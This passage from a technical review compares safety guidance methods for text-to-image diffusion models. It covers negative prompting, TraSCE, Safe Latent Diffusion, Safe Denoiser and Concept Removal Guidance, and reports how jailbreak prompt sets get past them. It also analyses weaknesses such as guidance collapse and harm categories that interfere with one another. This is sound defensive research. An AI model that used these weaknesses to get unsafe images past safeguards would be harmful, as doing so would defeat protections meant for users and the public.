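Without a negative prompt, the rates were 85.26%, 87.37% and 93.68%, so even the standard formula stopped most of the attacks. Each set has 95 prompts. On K16, moving the anchor cut the number of unsafe pictures from 33 to 11, and adding the steering step cut it to 2.

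The theory does not fully explain the second row of the table. If the steering step worked only by closing the gap, then under the old anchor it should have pushed the output towards the negative prompt's prediction and raised the rate on K16. Instead the rate fell from 34.74% to 13.82%, so the step must do something else as well. Perhaps jailbreak prompts are fragile, and a small change to the half-finished picture is enough to stop some of them from working.

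The complete method also did better than standard negative prompts on three other sets of jailbreak prompts. The rate fell from 44.44% to 16.60% on MMA-Diffusion, from 24.00% to 3.97% on P4D and from 7.80% to 0.70% on UnLearnDiffAtk. All these prompts predate the method, so the results don't measure how well it would resist an attacker who knew its formula and wrote prompts against it.

Violence was harder to suppress. On 750 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the attack success rate was 99.6% for the model without any protection. With "violence, blood" as the negative prompt, the standard formula lowered the rate only to 94.8%, while TraSCE lowered it to 50.0%. Jain and colleagues treat these figures as indicative only, because violence is loosely defined and the automatic detector makes mistakes.

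On FLUX.1-dev, a newer image model that uses flow matching, TraSCE reduced attack success on the three Ring-A-Bell sets from 82.11%, 82.11% and 83.16% to 7.37%, 3.16% and 9.47%. The rate on P4D fell from 49.01% to 2.65%. On I2P, a collection of unsafe prompts, the number of pictures that NudeNet flagged fell from 605 to 10, while the best rival erasure method left 173. FID on ordinary prompts rose slightly, from 20.41 to 21.41. None of the FLUX.1-dev tests included a standard negative prompt, so they don't show how well one would have done or how much the new anchor contributed.

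### Lost objects and lost time

Suppressing one kind of object can also make a model worse at drawing others. Jain and colleagues took ten kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and parachutes, suppressed one at a time and asked the model for all ten. Without suppression, an image classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of pictures. With suppression, that fell to 0.06% for the suppressed object and 55.8% for the other nine.

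Most of this damage comes from negative prompting in general. Standard negative prompts gave about the same accuracy on the other objects, 56.9%, but were worse at removing the suppressed object, which the classifier still recognised 19.4% of the time. The prediction for "golf ball" probably includes many features common to any clear photograph of an object, and the formula subtracts those too. Two methods that edit the model's weights, using a list of concepts to preserve, kept accuracy on the other objects at 78.5% and 79.8%.

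The new anchor needs a third prediction at every step. On one A100 graphics processor, this raised the average time per picture from 5.45 to 6.80 seconds. Adding the steering step raised it to 14.29 seconds, because the software has to compute how changes in z would affect the gap. On FLUX.1-dev, with a faster processor, the full method took 47.58 seconds instead of 29.62. A developer who finds the full method too slow could still get much of the benefit on Ring-A-Bell by using only the anchor, which adds about a quarter to the time.

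### A less favourable test

TraSCE's designers reported its best results. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) retested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found attack success rates of 16.8% on K16, 22.1% on K38 and 15.8% on K77. On MMA-Diffusion the rate was 49.0%, about three times the rate its designers reported. For violence the rate was between 54.0% and 68.0%.

Choi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they used different detector settings. When they also switched to another sampler, the procedure for turning predictions into denoising steps, TraSCE's rate on P4D fell from 29.1% to 13.9%. Results for other safeguards vary similarly between studies. SAFREE, which filters the numerical form of the prompt, let through 55.78% of the K16 attacks in tests by Jain and colleagues and 50.5% in those by Choi and colleagues, while *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026)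 reports 27.8% on Ring-A-Bell. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

Within the study by Choi and colleagues, TraSCE did scarcely better on Ring-A-Bell than a simple method that they call negative prompting, which scored 21.1%, 21.1% and 16.8%. At first sight this suggests that the repairs achieve nothing. But their negative prompting is yet another formula:

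ε̂ = ε(p) − λ × [ε(n) − ε(∅)]

Here λ is a fixed scale, and the anchor is the prediction for the user's prompt. The difference is between the predictions for the negative prompt and the empty prompt, so it does not vanish when a jailbreak prompt makes ε(p) equal to ε(n). In that case, with λ = 1, the output is ε(∅). The simple method therefore also protects against guidance collapse, so the near-tie is not evidence against moving the anchor away from the negative prompt.

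Their own method keeps this formula but adjusts the scale at every step. It estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present from

‖ε(p) − ε(∅)‖² − ‖ε(p) − ε(n)‖²

where ‖…‖ means length. The value is high when the user's prompt pulls the prediction far from the empty prompt's and close to the negative prompt's. The software adds up this evidence over the steps so far, together with a forecast based on the current estimate of the finished picture. Below a threshold it leaves the prompted prediction alone, and above it the scale grows in proportion to the excess. A small gap between ε(p) and ε(n) thus makes the correction stronger, whereas in the standard formula it makes the correction weaker.

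In tests, this method reduced attack success to between 1.1% and 2.1% on Ring-A-Bell and between 25.2% and 29.6% for violence. It took 4.80 seconds per picture, compared with 11.59 for TraSCE. The method relies on ε(n) and ε(∅) being different, so it would lose its effect if an empty prompt already produced the unwanted content.

### Is the new anchor neutral?

Jain and colleagues describe the unconditional prediction as neutral and conservative because it "carries no explicit conditioning" on the attacker's prompt. This is a good reason to think that an attacker can't change the prediction directly by choosing different words, but not that the prediction is free of nudity. They did not measure how often it leads to an unsafe picture (the next section looks at studies that did).

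The unconditional prediction also depends partly on the prompt, because the network makes it for the half-finished picture z, which the prompt has been shaping since the first step. If z already shows the outline of a naked figure, the network may complete the figure even with an empty prompt. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* gives a reason to expect this. A model trained on both cats and trucks can denoise either, so its unconditional prediction remains good when the picture in progress shows something forbidden. Switching to an empty prompt halfway through therefore doesn't have the same effect as starting with one.

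The ablation supports the narrower claim that the empty prompt is a safer anchor than the negative prompt for these attacks. That would be true even if the empty prompt's prediction contained some nudity, as long as it contained less than the negative prompt's. *SafeCFG* (2024) changes the unconditional (empty-prompt) prediction for harmful content and leaves it as it is for clean content, so it does not assume that the empty prompt is already safe.

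### When a negative prompt takes effect

Each denoising step starts from the picture left by the one before, so the timing of a negative prompt matters as well as its formula. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, by Ban, Wang and colleagues, was an early study of this in 2024, using Stable Diffusion 2 and 30 denoising steps. They examined the model's attention maps, which show the parts of the picture each word affects. For a picture of a woman, the attention for "glasses" settled on her face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt.

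The two prompts share no information except through the half-finished picture, so a negative prompt for glasses can't take effect until the picture contains a face. The subtraction can cancel the object only once both prompts' predictions put it in the same place. Averaged over ten pairs of prompts and ten random starting points, the influence of negative nouns peaked at about step 5, while that of adjectives such as "ugly" levelled off at about step 10. In one failed attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative prompt's prediction didn't place the plant in the right corner until step 8, when the plant was almost complete.

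Ban and colleagues also found that a negative prompt can create an object, an effect they call reverse activation. In one example, a picture made without a negative prompt had no glasses. When they used "glasses" as the negative prompt for only the first three steps, the finished picture had glasses.

The two prompts disagree here, so guidance collapse can't be the cause. In the trait formula, the ordinary prediction has 0 glasses and the negative prompt's has 1, so at a scale of 7.5 the result is 1 + 7.5 × (0 − 1) = −6.5, a severe overcorrection. Ban and colleagues argue that on a nearly blank background, subtracting an object's pattern leaves a pattern of that object, just as adding it would. The model's ordinary prediction then starts to move towards the object. The negative prompt cancels that movement while it stays in place, but the movement continues once the prompt is removed, because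 predictions at neighbouring steps are nearly the same, with a similarity of up to 99.5% over most of the process.

The evidence for the first part of this explanation comes from tests on five pairs of prompts, where the negative prompt did push the ordinary prediction towards the object it named. The evidence for reverse activation itself is a couple of example pictures, with no estimate of how common it is. Reverse activation also requires removing the negative prompt partway through generation, which standard software doesn't do by default.

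Ban and colleagues recommended using the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15 when removing objects. In their trials, a negative prompt that started at step 1 needed about ten steps to remove an object, one that started at step 6 needed about four, and one that started after step 11 failed. The shorter window preserved the background, as intended, but removed the object less often. GPT-4V judged the removal successful in 54% of cases, compared with 63% when the negative prompt was active throughout. Human judges put the figures at 65% and 80%. The advice suits picture editing better than safety, where failing to remove an object matters more than changing the background.

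### Later evidence on timing

Later papers have repeated the idea of reverse activation more than they have tested it. *VSF* summarises it, and *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) deliberately uses the push towards unexpected content to get unusual designs.

The delay has more support, although explanations for it differ. *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (2025) attributes it to the gap between the two predictions, which is small at first because the video is still almost pure noise. By the time the gap has grown, the ordinary prompt has fixed the layout, and the negative prompt can weaken unwanted content but no longer prevent it. If so, the remedy is to make the negative prompt take effect sooner, which is nearly the opposite of what Ban and colleagues advised.

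*Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) also supports early use. Its version of negative guidance, which works inside the model's attention layers, kept most of its benefit when it ran for only the first quarter of the steps. This only partly conflicts with the earlier study, because a quarter of 30 steps is seven or eight, which includes the peak at step 5. The two studies also used different measures, since the later one scored general picture quality and the match with the prompt instead of counting removed objects. *SP-Guard* (2025), a safety method, takes a middle course by estimating how risky the prompt is during the first few steps, then applying its strongest guidance and reducing it towards the end.

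No fixed window works for every model, because some newer ones need very few steps. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that a safeguard called Safety-Guided Flow normally acts only in the first 20% of the process. In a model that makes a picture in four steps, that window contains no steps, so the safeguard does nothing.

An alternative is to adjust the guidance scale to the picture in progress. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues multiply the scale by P/(1 − P), where P is the estimated probability that the picture shows the forbidden content. The factor is 0.01 when P is 1%, 1 when it is 50% and 9 when it is 90%. P starts low because the content can't be predicted from noise, so the guidance is weak in the early steps, where reverse activation would begin. In a test with Stable Diffusion 2, the step with the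 strongest guidance varied between prompts and even between pictures. The test used only five prompts and did not use a detector to check whether the unwanted objects had gone.

Choi and colleagues tried a modified version on jailbreak prompts. For nudity on Ring-A-Bell, it was no better than their fixed scale, with rates of 20.0% to 22.1%. On MMA-Diffusion it reduced the rate from 45.3% to 13.9%, and for violence it reduced the range from 62.8–76.0% to 35.2–40.0%. They found it hard to tune because settings that made it safer also made ordinary pictures worse.

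*Decoupled Safety Control* traces such problems to a design choice in many safeguards, which use one description of the unsafe content to decide what to avoid, whether it is present, what correction to make and how long to keep making it. The paper's method makes these decisions separately at each step. It can suppress the content, suppress it more cautiously to protect the rest of the picture, or leave the existing safeguard to work alone. Adding it to SAFREE reduced attack success from 27.8% to 2.5% on Ring-A-Bell and from 60.1% to 16.7% on MMA-Diffusion.

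## What happens when the unconditional prediction is itself unsafe?

No published study appears to report how often an image model generates unsafe images from an empty prompt. This rate matters for every method that uses the unconditional prediction as its anchor, including TraSCE. A developer could easily measure it by generating a few thousand images from an empty prompt and running a nudity detector on them. Without that measurement, the closest evidence comes from prompts that are harmless or at least contain no request for anything unsafe.

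### Nudity from harmless prompts

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) examined Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned from LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web pictures. LAION's makers had labelled potentially inappropriate pictures but not removed them, and Stable Diffusion's developers kept them. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using prompts such as "Japanese body" and "Nigerian body". NudeNet detected explicit nudity in 35% of the pictures on average and in over 75% of those for Japan. About 90% of the 100 training pictures closest to "Japanese body" were also explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

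The model had therefore learned an association that its users didn't ask for, and its unconditional prediction comes from the same training pictures. But the researchers chose the word "body" because it is ambiguous, so 35% is probably well above the rate for an empty prompt.

The same team built I2P, a prompt set that several later studies use. They searched Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures, for 26 keywords such as "violence" and "nudity", and collected the 4,703 prompts behind the results. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, but NudeNet or Q16, which detects a wider range of harmful content, flagged 39% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made from them as inappropriate. The search selected prompts whose pictures resembled unwanted content, so the 39% isn't the rate for ordinary prompts. Q16 also flags some harmless pictures.

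Two other studies from 2022 used simpler prompts. *Fake it till you make it* generated pictures for 100 classes of object and animal with Stable Diffusion's safety filter switched off, and found nudity in two of them: "sarong", especially when the prompt included a definition containing the word "body", and "ski mask" with certain backgrounds. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, the prompts were single terms, some of them sexual, and the safety filter blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of the total. The true share of unsafe pictures could be higher or lower, because the filter missed some explicit pictures and blacked out pictures of a "system clock".

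Explicit pictures thus seem uncommon when the prompt has nothing to do with the human body. But even a low rate for empty prompts would not show that the anchor is safe, because the unconditional prediction also depends on the half-finished picture.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues' safeguard adds a third prediction to classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s × [ε(p) − ε(∅) − μ × (ε(n) − ε(∅))]

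Here n is a list of twenty unwanted things, from "hate" and "harassment" to "brutality" and "cruelty". The safety direction is ε(n) − ε(∅), the change that would make an ordinary picture more like the list, and the formula subtracts it. The weight μ lies between 0 and 1, and the software works it out separately for each number in the prediction:

1. It subtracts ε(n) from ε(p).
2. Where the result is at or above a threshold, it sets μ to 0 and leaves that part of the picture alone.
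3. Elsewhere it multiplies the size of the result by a large constant and caps the product at 1. (The published equation prints "max" at this point, but the text describes a cap.)

The software can also wait a few warm-up steps before correcting, and it carries part of each correction into later steps. Schramowski and colleagues defined four settings of increasing strength, which lowered the share of inappropriate pictures on I2P from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. A standard negative prompt lowered it to 18%. They estimate that most of the remaining 9% are false alarms. At the strongest setting, FID on ordinary prompts worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, though people comparing the pictures slightly preferred the corrected ones.

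On the "body" prompts, the second-strongest setting lowered the average rate of nudity from 35% to 9.25% and the rate for Japan to 12%. The safeguard reduced the learned association but did not remove it, since the countries with the most nudity before the correction still tended to have the most after it (rank correlation 0.52).

### A worked example

Suppose the prediction for the unwanted list contains 1.0 unit of nudity and the unconditional prediction contains 0.7. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a safety direction that contains only 0.3 units. If the unconditional prediction contained no nudity, the safety direction would contain the full 1.0.

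At a given weight, the correction now removes less than a third as much nudity. Anything else in the direction, such as a bedroom in the background, keeps its full size if the baseline doesn't share it. A developer could compensate by multiplying the weight by 3.3, but that would also subtract 3.3 times as much of the bedroom. If the baseline also held 1.0 unit of nudity, no weight would remove any, and if it held more, subtracting the direction would add nudity.

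The effect on the finished picture depends on μ. Where μ is 1, two of the unconditional terms cancel and the formula becomes

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s × [ε(p) − ε(n)]

which is the one that TraSCE starts from. A jailbreak prompt that also holds 1.0 unit gives 0.7 + 7.5 × (1.0 − 1.0) = 0.7, so the output has exactly as much nudity as the baseline. A harmless prompt that holds 0.7 units gives 0.7 + 7.5 × (0.7 − 1.0) = −1.55, an overcorrection.

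The weight μ grows with the difference between ε(p) and ε(n), so it falls to zero when the two are equal, which is when the user's prompt is most dangerous. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* and argue that the weight should rise with the danger. In practice the problem affects only very close matches. At the second-strongest setting the constant is 2,000, so μ already reaches 1 at a difference of 0.0005.

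### How much should the software subtract?

Kim and colleagues derived the weight that would remove unsafe content exactly. They work with the model's estimate of the clean picture, which contains the same information as its estimate of the noise. For a half-finished picture, an ideal estimate is the average of all the training pictures that the noise could be hiding, with the likelier ones counting for more. Suppose someone sorted all the training pictures into safe and unsafe, and let P be the probability that an unsafe one lies under the noise. The unconditional estimate is then a mixture:

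unconditional = (1 − P) × safe + P × unsafe

Solving for the safe part gives their theorem, rewritten here in terms of P:

safe = unconditional + P/(1 − P) × (unconditional − unsafe)

In the first equation, P is the amount of unwanted content in the baseline, and it changes as the picture develops. At the start, when the picture is pure noise, P is the share of an ideal model's pictures from an empty prompt that would be unsafe. As an explicit picture takes shape, P approaches 1, whatever its starting value.

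In the worked example, P is 0.7 and the difference in the second equation contains −0.3 units of nudity. Multiplying that difference by the correct weight, 0.7/0.3 or about 2.33, gives −0.7, which cancels the nudity in the baseline. The weight grows just enough to make up for the shrinking difference.

Kim and colleagues illustrated this with a model whose "pictures" are points on a plane, some of them in an unsafe region. They ran it with half the exact weight, the exact weight and double. The middle column applies the same three weights to the worked example:

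| Weight | Nudity left, from 0.7 | Where the points landed |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.35 | some in the unsafe region |
| Exact | 0 | all over the safe region and nowhere else |
| Double | −0.7 | only in safe places well away from the unsafe region |

Doubling the weight kept the points out of the unsafe region but also out of the safe area next to it. In a real image model, this might mean losing pictures of people in swimwear along with the nudes.

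### Estimating the probability

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* derives the same weight differently. Koulischer and colleagues aim to generate pictures with probability proportional to p(x) × (1 − P), which is the model's ordinary probability for a picture x multiplied by the chance that it is not the forbidden kind. The factor P/(1 − P) appears when they take the slope of the logarithm of this product.

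Koulischer and colleagues tested this on single numbers drawn from several clusters, one of which was forbidden. With the exact P, their method reproduced the permitted clusters perfectly, but a constant weight failed completely. The difference between the two predictions grows with distance from the forbidden content, so a constant weight pushes hardest where it is least needed. The researchers caution that the failure may be less drastic in real pictures, which consist of many numbers.

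For a real model, P has to be estimated. Dynamic Negative Guidance starts with a guess and updates it at each step, depending on whether the forbidden-content prediction or the unconditional one better fits the path so far. The starting guess should be the share of unwanted pictures in the unconditional output. That share seems never to have been published for nudity, and Koulischer and colleagues simply expect it to be low.

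If the developer guesses 1% when the true share is 10%, the factor P/(1 − P) starts at 1/99 instead of 1/9, eleven times too small. Each update multiplies the estimate of P by a number that doesn't depend on the guess, so along the same path the estimate stays ten times too small. When the true P reaches 90%, the estimate is only 9%, and the factor is about 0.1 instead of 9. A second setting scales the whole correction, but no single value can correct an error that grows from elevenfold to about ninetyfold.

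Choi and colleagues raise two further objections. First, when P is close to 100%, a small error in it changes the factor a lot. The factor is 49 when P is 98% and 99 when P is 99%, so working versions have to cap it. Second, the method treats "everything except the unwanted concept" as a single alternative. This makes sense for a model that draws ten kinds of object, but less sense for one that accepts any sentence as a prompt.

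### The Safe Denoiser in practice

Kim and colleagues represent unsafe content with example pictures instead of text descriptions. For the nudity tests, they collected 515 explicit pictures made from I2P prompts. At each step, their software estimates the unsafe part as a weighted average of these pictures, giving the most weight to those most likely to become the current image when noise is added.

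Calculating the exact weight would require comparisons with every safe picture in the training data, which is impossible with billions of them. The software instead uses the average likelihood of the stored unsafe pictures, multiplied by a constant that the developer tunes. It makes the correction only when the estimated danger passes a threshold, and only in the early steps, because a blend of stored pictures would spoil fine details later.

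When Kim and colleagues add this method to another safeguard, they replace the unconditional prediction only where it serves as the anchor and leave it unchanged in the subtraction. Cleaning it in both places can increase the unwanted trait, as the trait formula showed. Replacing only the anchor avoids that. If the anchor goes from 0.7 units of nudity to 0 and nothing else changes, the result of that step has 0.7 units less.

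On Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding the Safe Denoiser changed the attack success rates as follows:

| Existing safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% → 35.4% | 62.9% → 52.6% | 88.1% → 48.1% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% → 12.7% | 35.3% → 20.7% | 60.1% → 46.9% |

Used alone on MMA-Diffusion, it lowered the rate from 96.2% to 63.3% and added only 0.02 seconds to the usual 3.18 seconds per picture. The gains were smaller on a broader set of harmful prompts. Combined with Safe Latent Diffusion, it cut the average rate of inappropriate pictures from 17.0% to 15.1%, but the rates for hateful and shocking pictures rose slightly.

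These results don't show how much nudity the original baseline contained. Pushing away from stored nude pictures should make nudity rarer even if that baseline contained none, because nudity can also come from the user's prompt.

Kim and colleagues ran a closer test, using a model that was trained on photographs of faces and generates them without prompts. They treated women's faces as the unwanted content. A classifier counted 64.0% of the faces as female before the correction and 55.6% after it. With the exact weight and an exact estimate of the unsafe part, the share should have fallen to zero, but the correction approximates both and removed only about an eighth of the unwanted content. Sparse Repellency, a rival method that pushes the picture away from any stored example it gets too close to, lowered the share to 53.1% but made the faces visibly worse.

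The Safe Denoiser did much better on a narrower target. When a model that draws a requested class of object was asked for Chihuahuas, the denoiser cut the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as Chihuahuas from 68% to 0%. Perhaps a limited set of stored pictures represents one breed of dog better than it represents women's faces in general. Nudity in ordinary pictures probably varies more than Chihuahuas do, so the face test is probably the better guide to how well the denoiser would suppress nudity.

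### Evidence measured from the baseline

Concept Removal Guidance, the method that Choi and colleagues published in June 2026, uses as its evidence an estimate of what they call concept presence, the average log-probability that a picture made from the user's prompt shows the unwanted concept. From this they derive the difference given earlier, which is the prompted prediction's squared distance from the unconditional prediction minus its squared distance from the negative prompt's prediction. The method therefore uses the unconditional prediction as the standard for judging whether a picture is unsafe.

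If the baseline contains nudity, the method finds less evidence of it in the prompt. Suppose the jailbreak prompt and the negative prompt both contain 1.0 unit of nudity. With a baseline of 0, the difference in squared distances is 1.0² − 0² = 1. With a baseline of 0.7, it is 0.3² − 0² = 0.09. The picture is just as explicit, but the evidence has fallen by 91% and may no longer reach the threshold that triggers the correction.

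The correction also gets smaller, because it makes only the smallest change that brings the evidence down to the threshold. If the threshold is zero and evidence from earlier steps is left out, the corrected prediction lands midway between the negative prompt's prediction and the unconditional one. This midpoint is at 0.5 units with the clean baseline and 0.85 with the unsafe one. Choi and colleagues also multiply the correction by a constant, which moves the corrected prediction past the midpoint.

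Their results suggest that this problem is not severe in the models they tested. Besides its success on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method did well on two newer models:

| Model | Prompt set | No safeguard | Concept Removal Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | P4D | 74.8% | 6.0% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 44.0% | 1.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | P4D | 67.5% | 6.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | MMA-Diffusion | 48.6% | 2.4% |

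If the unconditional predictions had been nearly as explicit as those for the negative prompt, the method should have found little evidence and made little difference. This argument is only indirect, because evidence can also come from features that usually accompany nudity, such as poses or settings.

The method also worked on artistic style. In a test with 30 people, the share of pictures they recognised as Van Gogh's style fell from 83.7% to 25.9%, while recognition of other artists' styles stayed at about 80%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on a well-chosen negative prompt and attackers who adapt to it may get through.

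Other safeguards compare directions instead of distances. *SP-Guard* sets its scale by the similarity between the user's prompt and the unsafe concepts, both measured from the empty prompt. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses the cosine between two such directions as a trigger. Shortening a direction doesn't by itself change the cosine, but other content in the direction can outweigh the nudity.

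Suppose the user's prompt adds 1.0 unit of nudity and 1.0 of beach to a clean baseline, and the unsafe concept adds 1.0 of nudity and 1.0 of bedroom. The cosine between these two directions is 0.5. If the baseline already holds 0.7 units of nudity, each direction carries only 0.3 of it, and the cosine falls to 0.3²/(0.3² + 1²), or about 0.08. A trigger that worked with the clean baseline could easily miss the same prompt with the unsafe one.

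### Corrections that leave the baseline out

Kil and colleagues pair each kind of unsafe content with a safe alternative, such as "naked body" with "clothed person". They measure both from the empty prompt and subtract one from the other:

[ε(safe) − ε(∅)] − [ε(unsafe) − ε(∅)] = ε(safe) − ε(unsafe)

The unconditional prediction cancels out of the correction. If the safe alternative has no nudity and the unsafe prediction has 1.0 unit, the correction is −1.0 whether the unconditional prediction has 0 units or 0.7. Kil and colleagues chose this form for another reason. They wanted to steer each part of the picture towards a specific replacement instead of only away from something.

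The baseline still affects the picture in two ways. It determines when the correction starts, through the cosine trigger, and it remains part of the ordinary guidance to which the software adds the correction.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleErasure*, use a similar subtraction in Infinity, an image model that predicts tokens at increasing resolutions instead of removing noise. For the tokens that its software judges relevant to the unsafe concept, the rule is

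logits = z(∅) + s × [z(safe) − z(unsafe)]

Here z(∅) is the logits for an empty prompt, which serve only as the anchor. The formula no longer includes the user's prompt because Wang and colleagues assume that unsafe meaning already dominates it for those tokens. They leave the first two of the twelve resolutions alone because these fix the overall layout, and they stop correcting after the sixth to eighth because the rest only add detail. Stopping early limits the slowdown, so a picture takes 2.54 seconds on average instead of 2.33.

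Kil and colleagues also point to a flaw in how most of these studies measure success. NudeNet and Q16 often classify meaningless noise as safe, so a safeguard can achieve a low attack success rate by ruining the pictures. The Safe Denoiser and Concept Removal Guidance papers partly guard against this by also reporting FID, but they measure it on harmless prompts, where a selective safeguard does little. Kil and colleagues instead use a model that can interpret pictures to classify them as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant to the prompt.

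### Borrowing another model's baseline

A developer could also replace the unconditional prediction. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues showed that this can improve picture quality after fine-tuning. They attribute the damage from fine-tuning to too little training on unconditional prediction, since the condition is removed from only 5–20% of the examples, and these often come from a small, specialised set of pictures. Their unconditional samples from fine-tuned models lacked recognisable detail, while those from the original Stable Diffusion looked plausible.

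The replacement prediction can come from a model other than the original model's ancestor. Zero-1-to-3 descends from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its best results came from using Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a visible-error score of 0.158 compared with 0.163 for version 1.4.

Phunyaphibarn and colleagues measured quality and did not test for unsafe content, so any consequence for safety is an inference. Fine-tuning may increase or decrease the nudity in the baseline, even when the new training is unrelated to it. If so, a safeguard that worked on the original model would need retesting.

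A cleaner baseline might also come from a model trained on filtered pictures, such as Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers removed sexual content from the training data. Schramowski and colleagues found that it produced nudity for 12% of the "body" prompts, compared with 36% for version 1.4. The improvement was much smaller on the sexual prompts in I2P, from 35% to 29%.

Whether a cleaner baseline would help depends on the formula. In the table below, a jailbreak prompt and the negative prompt both hold 1.0 unit of nudity, the scale is 7.5, and the developer replaces a baseline of 0.7 with one of 0.1:

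| Formula | Baseline 0.7 | Baseline 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.95 | 6.85 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, μ = 0.5 | 1.83 | 3.48 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, μ = 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In the first two rows, the cleaner baseline makes the output worse. The Safe Latent Diffusion formula gives the baseline a total weight of 1 − s × (1 − μ), which is positive only if μ is above 1 − 1/s, or about 0.87 at a scale of 7.5. Since μ can be 1 in one part of a picture and 0 in another, the same replacement could remove nudity in one place and add it elsewhere. Substituting a safer baseline therefore makes sense only for formulas that add the baseline more than they subtract it.

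Filtering the training data, by contrast, changes all three predictions together. With Safe Latent Diffusion added, Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced nudity for 6% of the "body" prompts, compared with 9% for version 1.4. Erasing a concept from a finished model's weights may combine less well with guidance. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that adding negative-prompt methods to such models often helped little or weakened the defence.

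### When different harms get in each other's way

So far the negative prompt has been a single concept, but a public service has to block many kinds of content at once. *When Safety Collides* (2026) found that safety directions for different harms can interfere with one another. Its authors took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts and applied Safe Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different parts of the usual list of twenty terms. These are the shares of pictures that the detectors flagged:

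| Terms in the negative prompt | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual terms | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence terms | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate terms | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All twenty terms | 48.8% | 13.6% |

The safeguard stopped nearly all the sexual pictures when it used only the sexual terms, but only about a quarter of them when it used the full list, which is the default. Using the full list weakened it less against violence, perhaps because more of the twenty terms concern violence.

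One explanation follows from the trait formula. A prediction for twenty things at once probably contains less nudity than a prediction for nudity alone. If it contains 0.8 units instead of 1.0, and the baseline contains 0.7, the safety direction contains 0.1 instead of 0.3. A prediction for "hate" might contain less nudity than the baseline, in which case subtracting the safety direction would add nudity. That would fit the rise from 67.2% to 72.4%.

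Two other results from *When Safety Collides* count against relying on this explanation. First, the rise is uncertain, because it shrank to 0.2 percentage points with a more detailed list of terms and became a slight fall on Stable Diffusion 3. Second, the same interference appears in SAFREE, which edits the numerical form of the prompt and doesn't subtract an unconditional prediction to find its safety direction. With SAFREE, the sexual terms alone lowered the rate from 67.2% to 32.6%, but all the categories together lowered it only to 63.0%. An unsafe baseline therefore can't be the whole cause. *When Safety Collides* attributes the interference to safety directions that point different ways and partly cancel when combined.

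The loss was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where the rate for sexual prompts was 51.0% without a safeguard, 7.8% with the sexual terms and 18.2% with all the terms.

The interference may explain why Safe Latent Diffusion does so badly against jailbreak prompts. When Choi and colleagues tested its strongest setting, 68.5–80.0% of Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded, compared with 89.5–92.6% without a safeguard. Yet at full strength its formula is almost the same as one that Jain and colleagues tested against nudity, with the empty prompt as anchor. That formula let through only 4–12%. If Choi and colleagues kept the default list, the list's breadth could account for much of the gap.

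*When Safety Collides* proposes correcting for one category at a time. At each step, the software compares the direction of the user's prompt with the direction for each category, picks the closest category and applies Safe Latent Diffusion with only that category's terms. At a guidance scale of 10, this reduced the share of harmful pictures from 27.4% to 13.3% on T2VSafetyBench, the source of the test prompts, and from 15.4% to 12.3% on I2P, with almost no change in picture quality. The method adds a prediction for every category at every step, and a picture that is both sexual and violent gets only one correction at a time.

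## What can guidance still subtract after a concept has been erased?

A safeguard that uses guidance is separate software that runs alongside the model, so anyone who has downloaded the model can leave it out. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to instead edit the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Concept erasure edits the weights and aims to stop the model from producing nudity, for example, even when people run it on their own computers.

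Erasing nudity from a model's weights can interfere with a negative prompt that a developer adds to catch whatever remains. The negative prompt subtracts the model's prediction for the word "nudity", and many erasure methods change that prediction.

### Guidance as a training target

Later studies often compare new erasure methods with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD applies guidance during training instead of during generation. It needs the name of the concept, c, but no training pictures. Each training step works like this:

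1. The model being edited starts to draw c and stops partway, leaving a half-finished picture.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that picture twice, once for c and once for an empty prompt.
3. The software combines the two predictions into a training target, ε₀(∅) − η × [ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅)], where ε₀ stands for the frozen copy's predictions and η sets the strength.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the edited model's prediction for c moves closer to the target.

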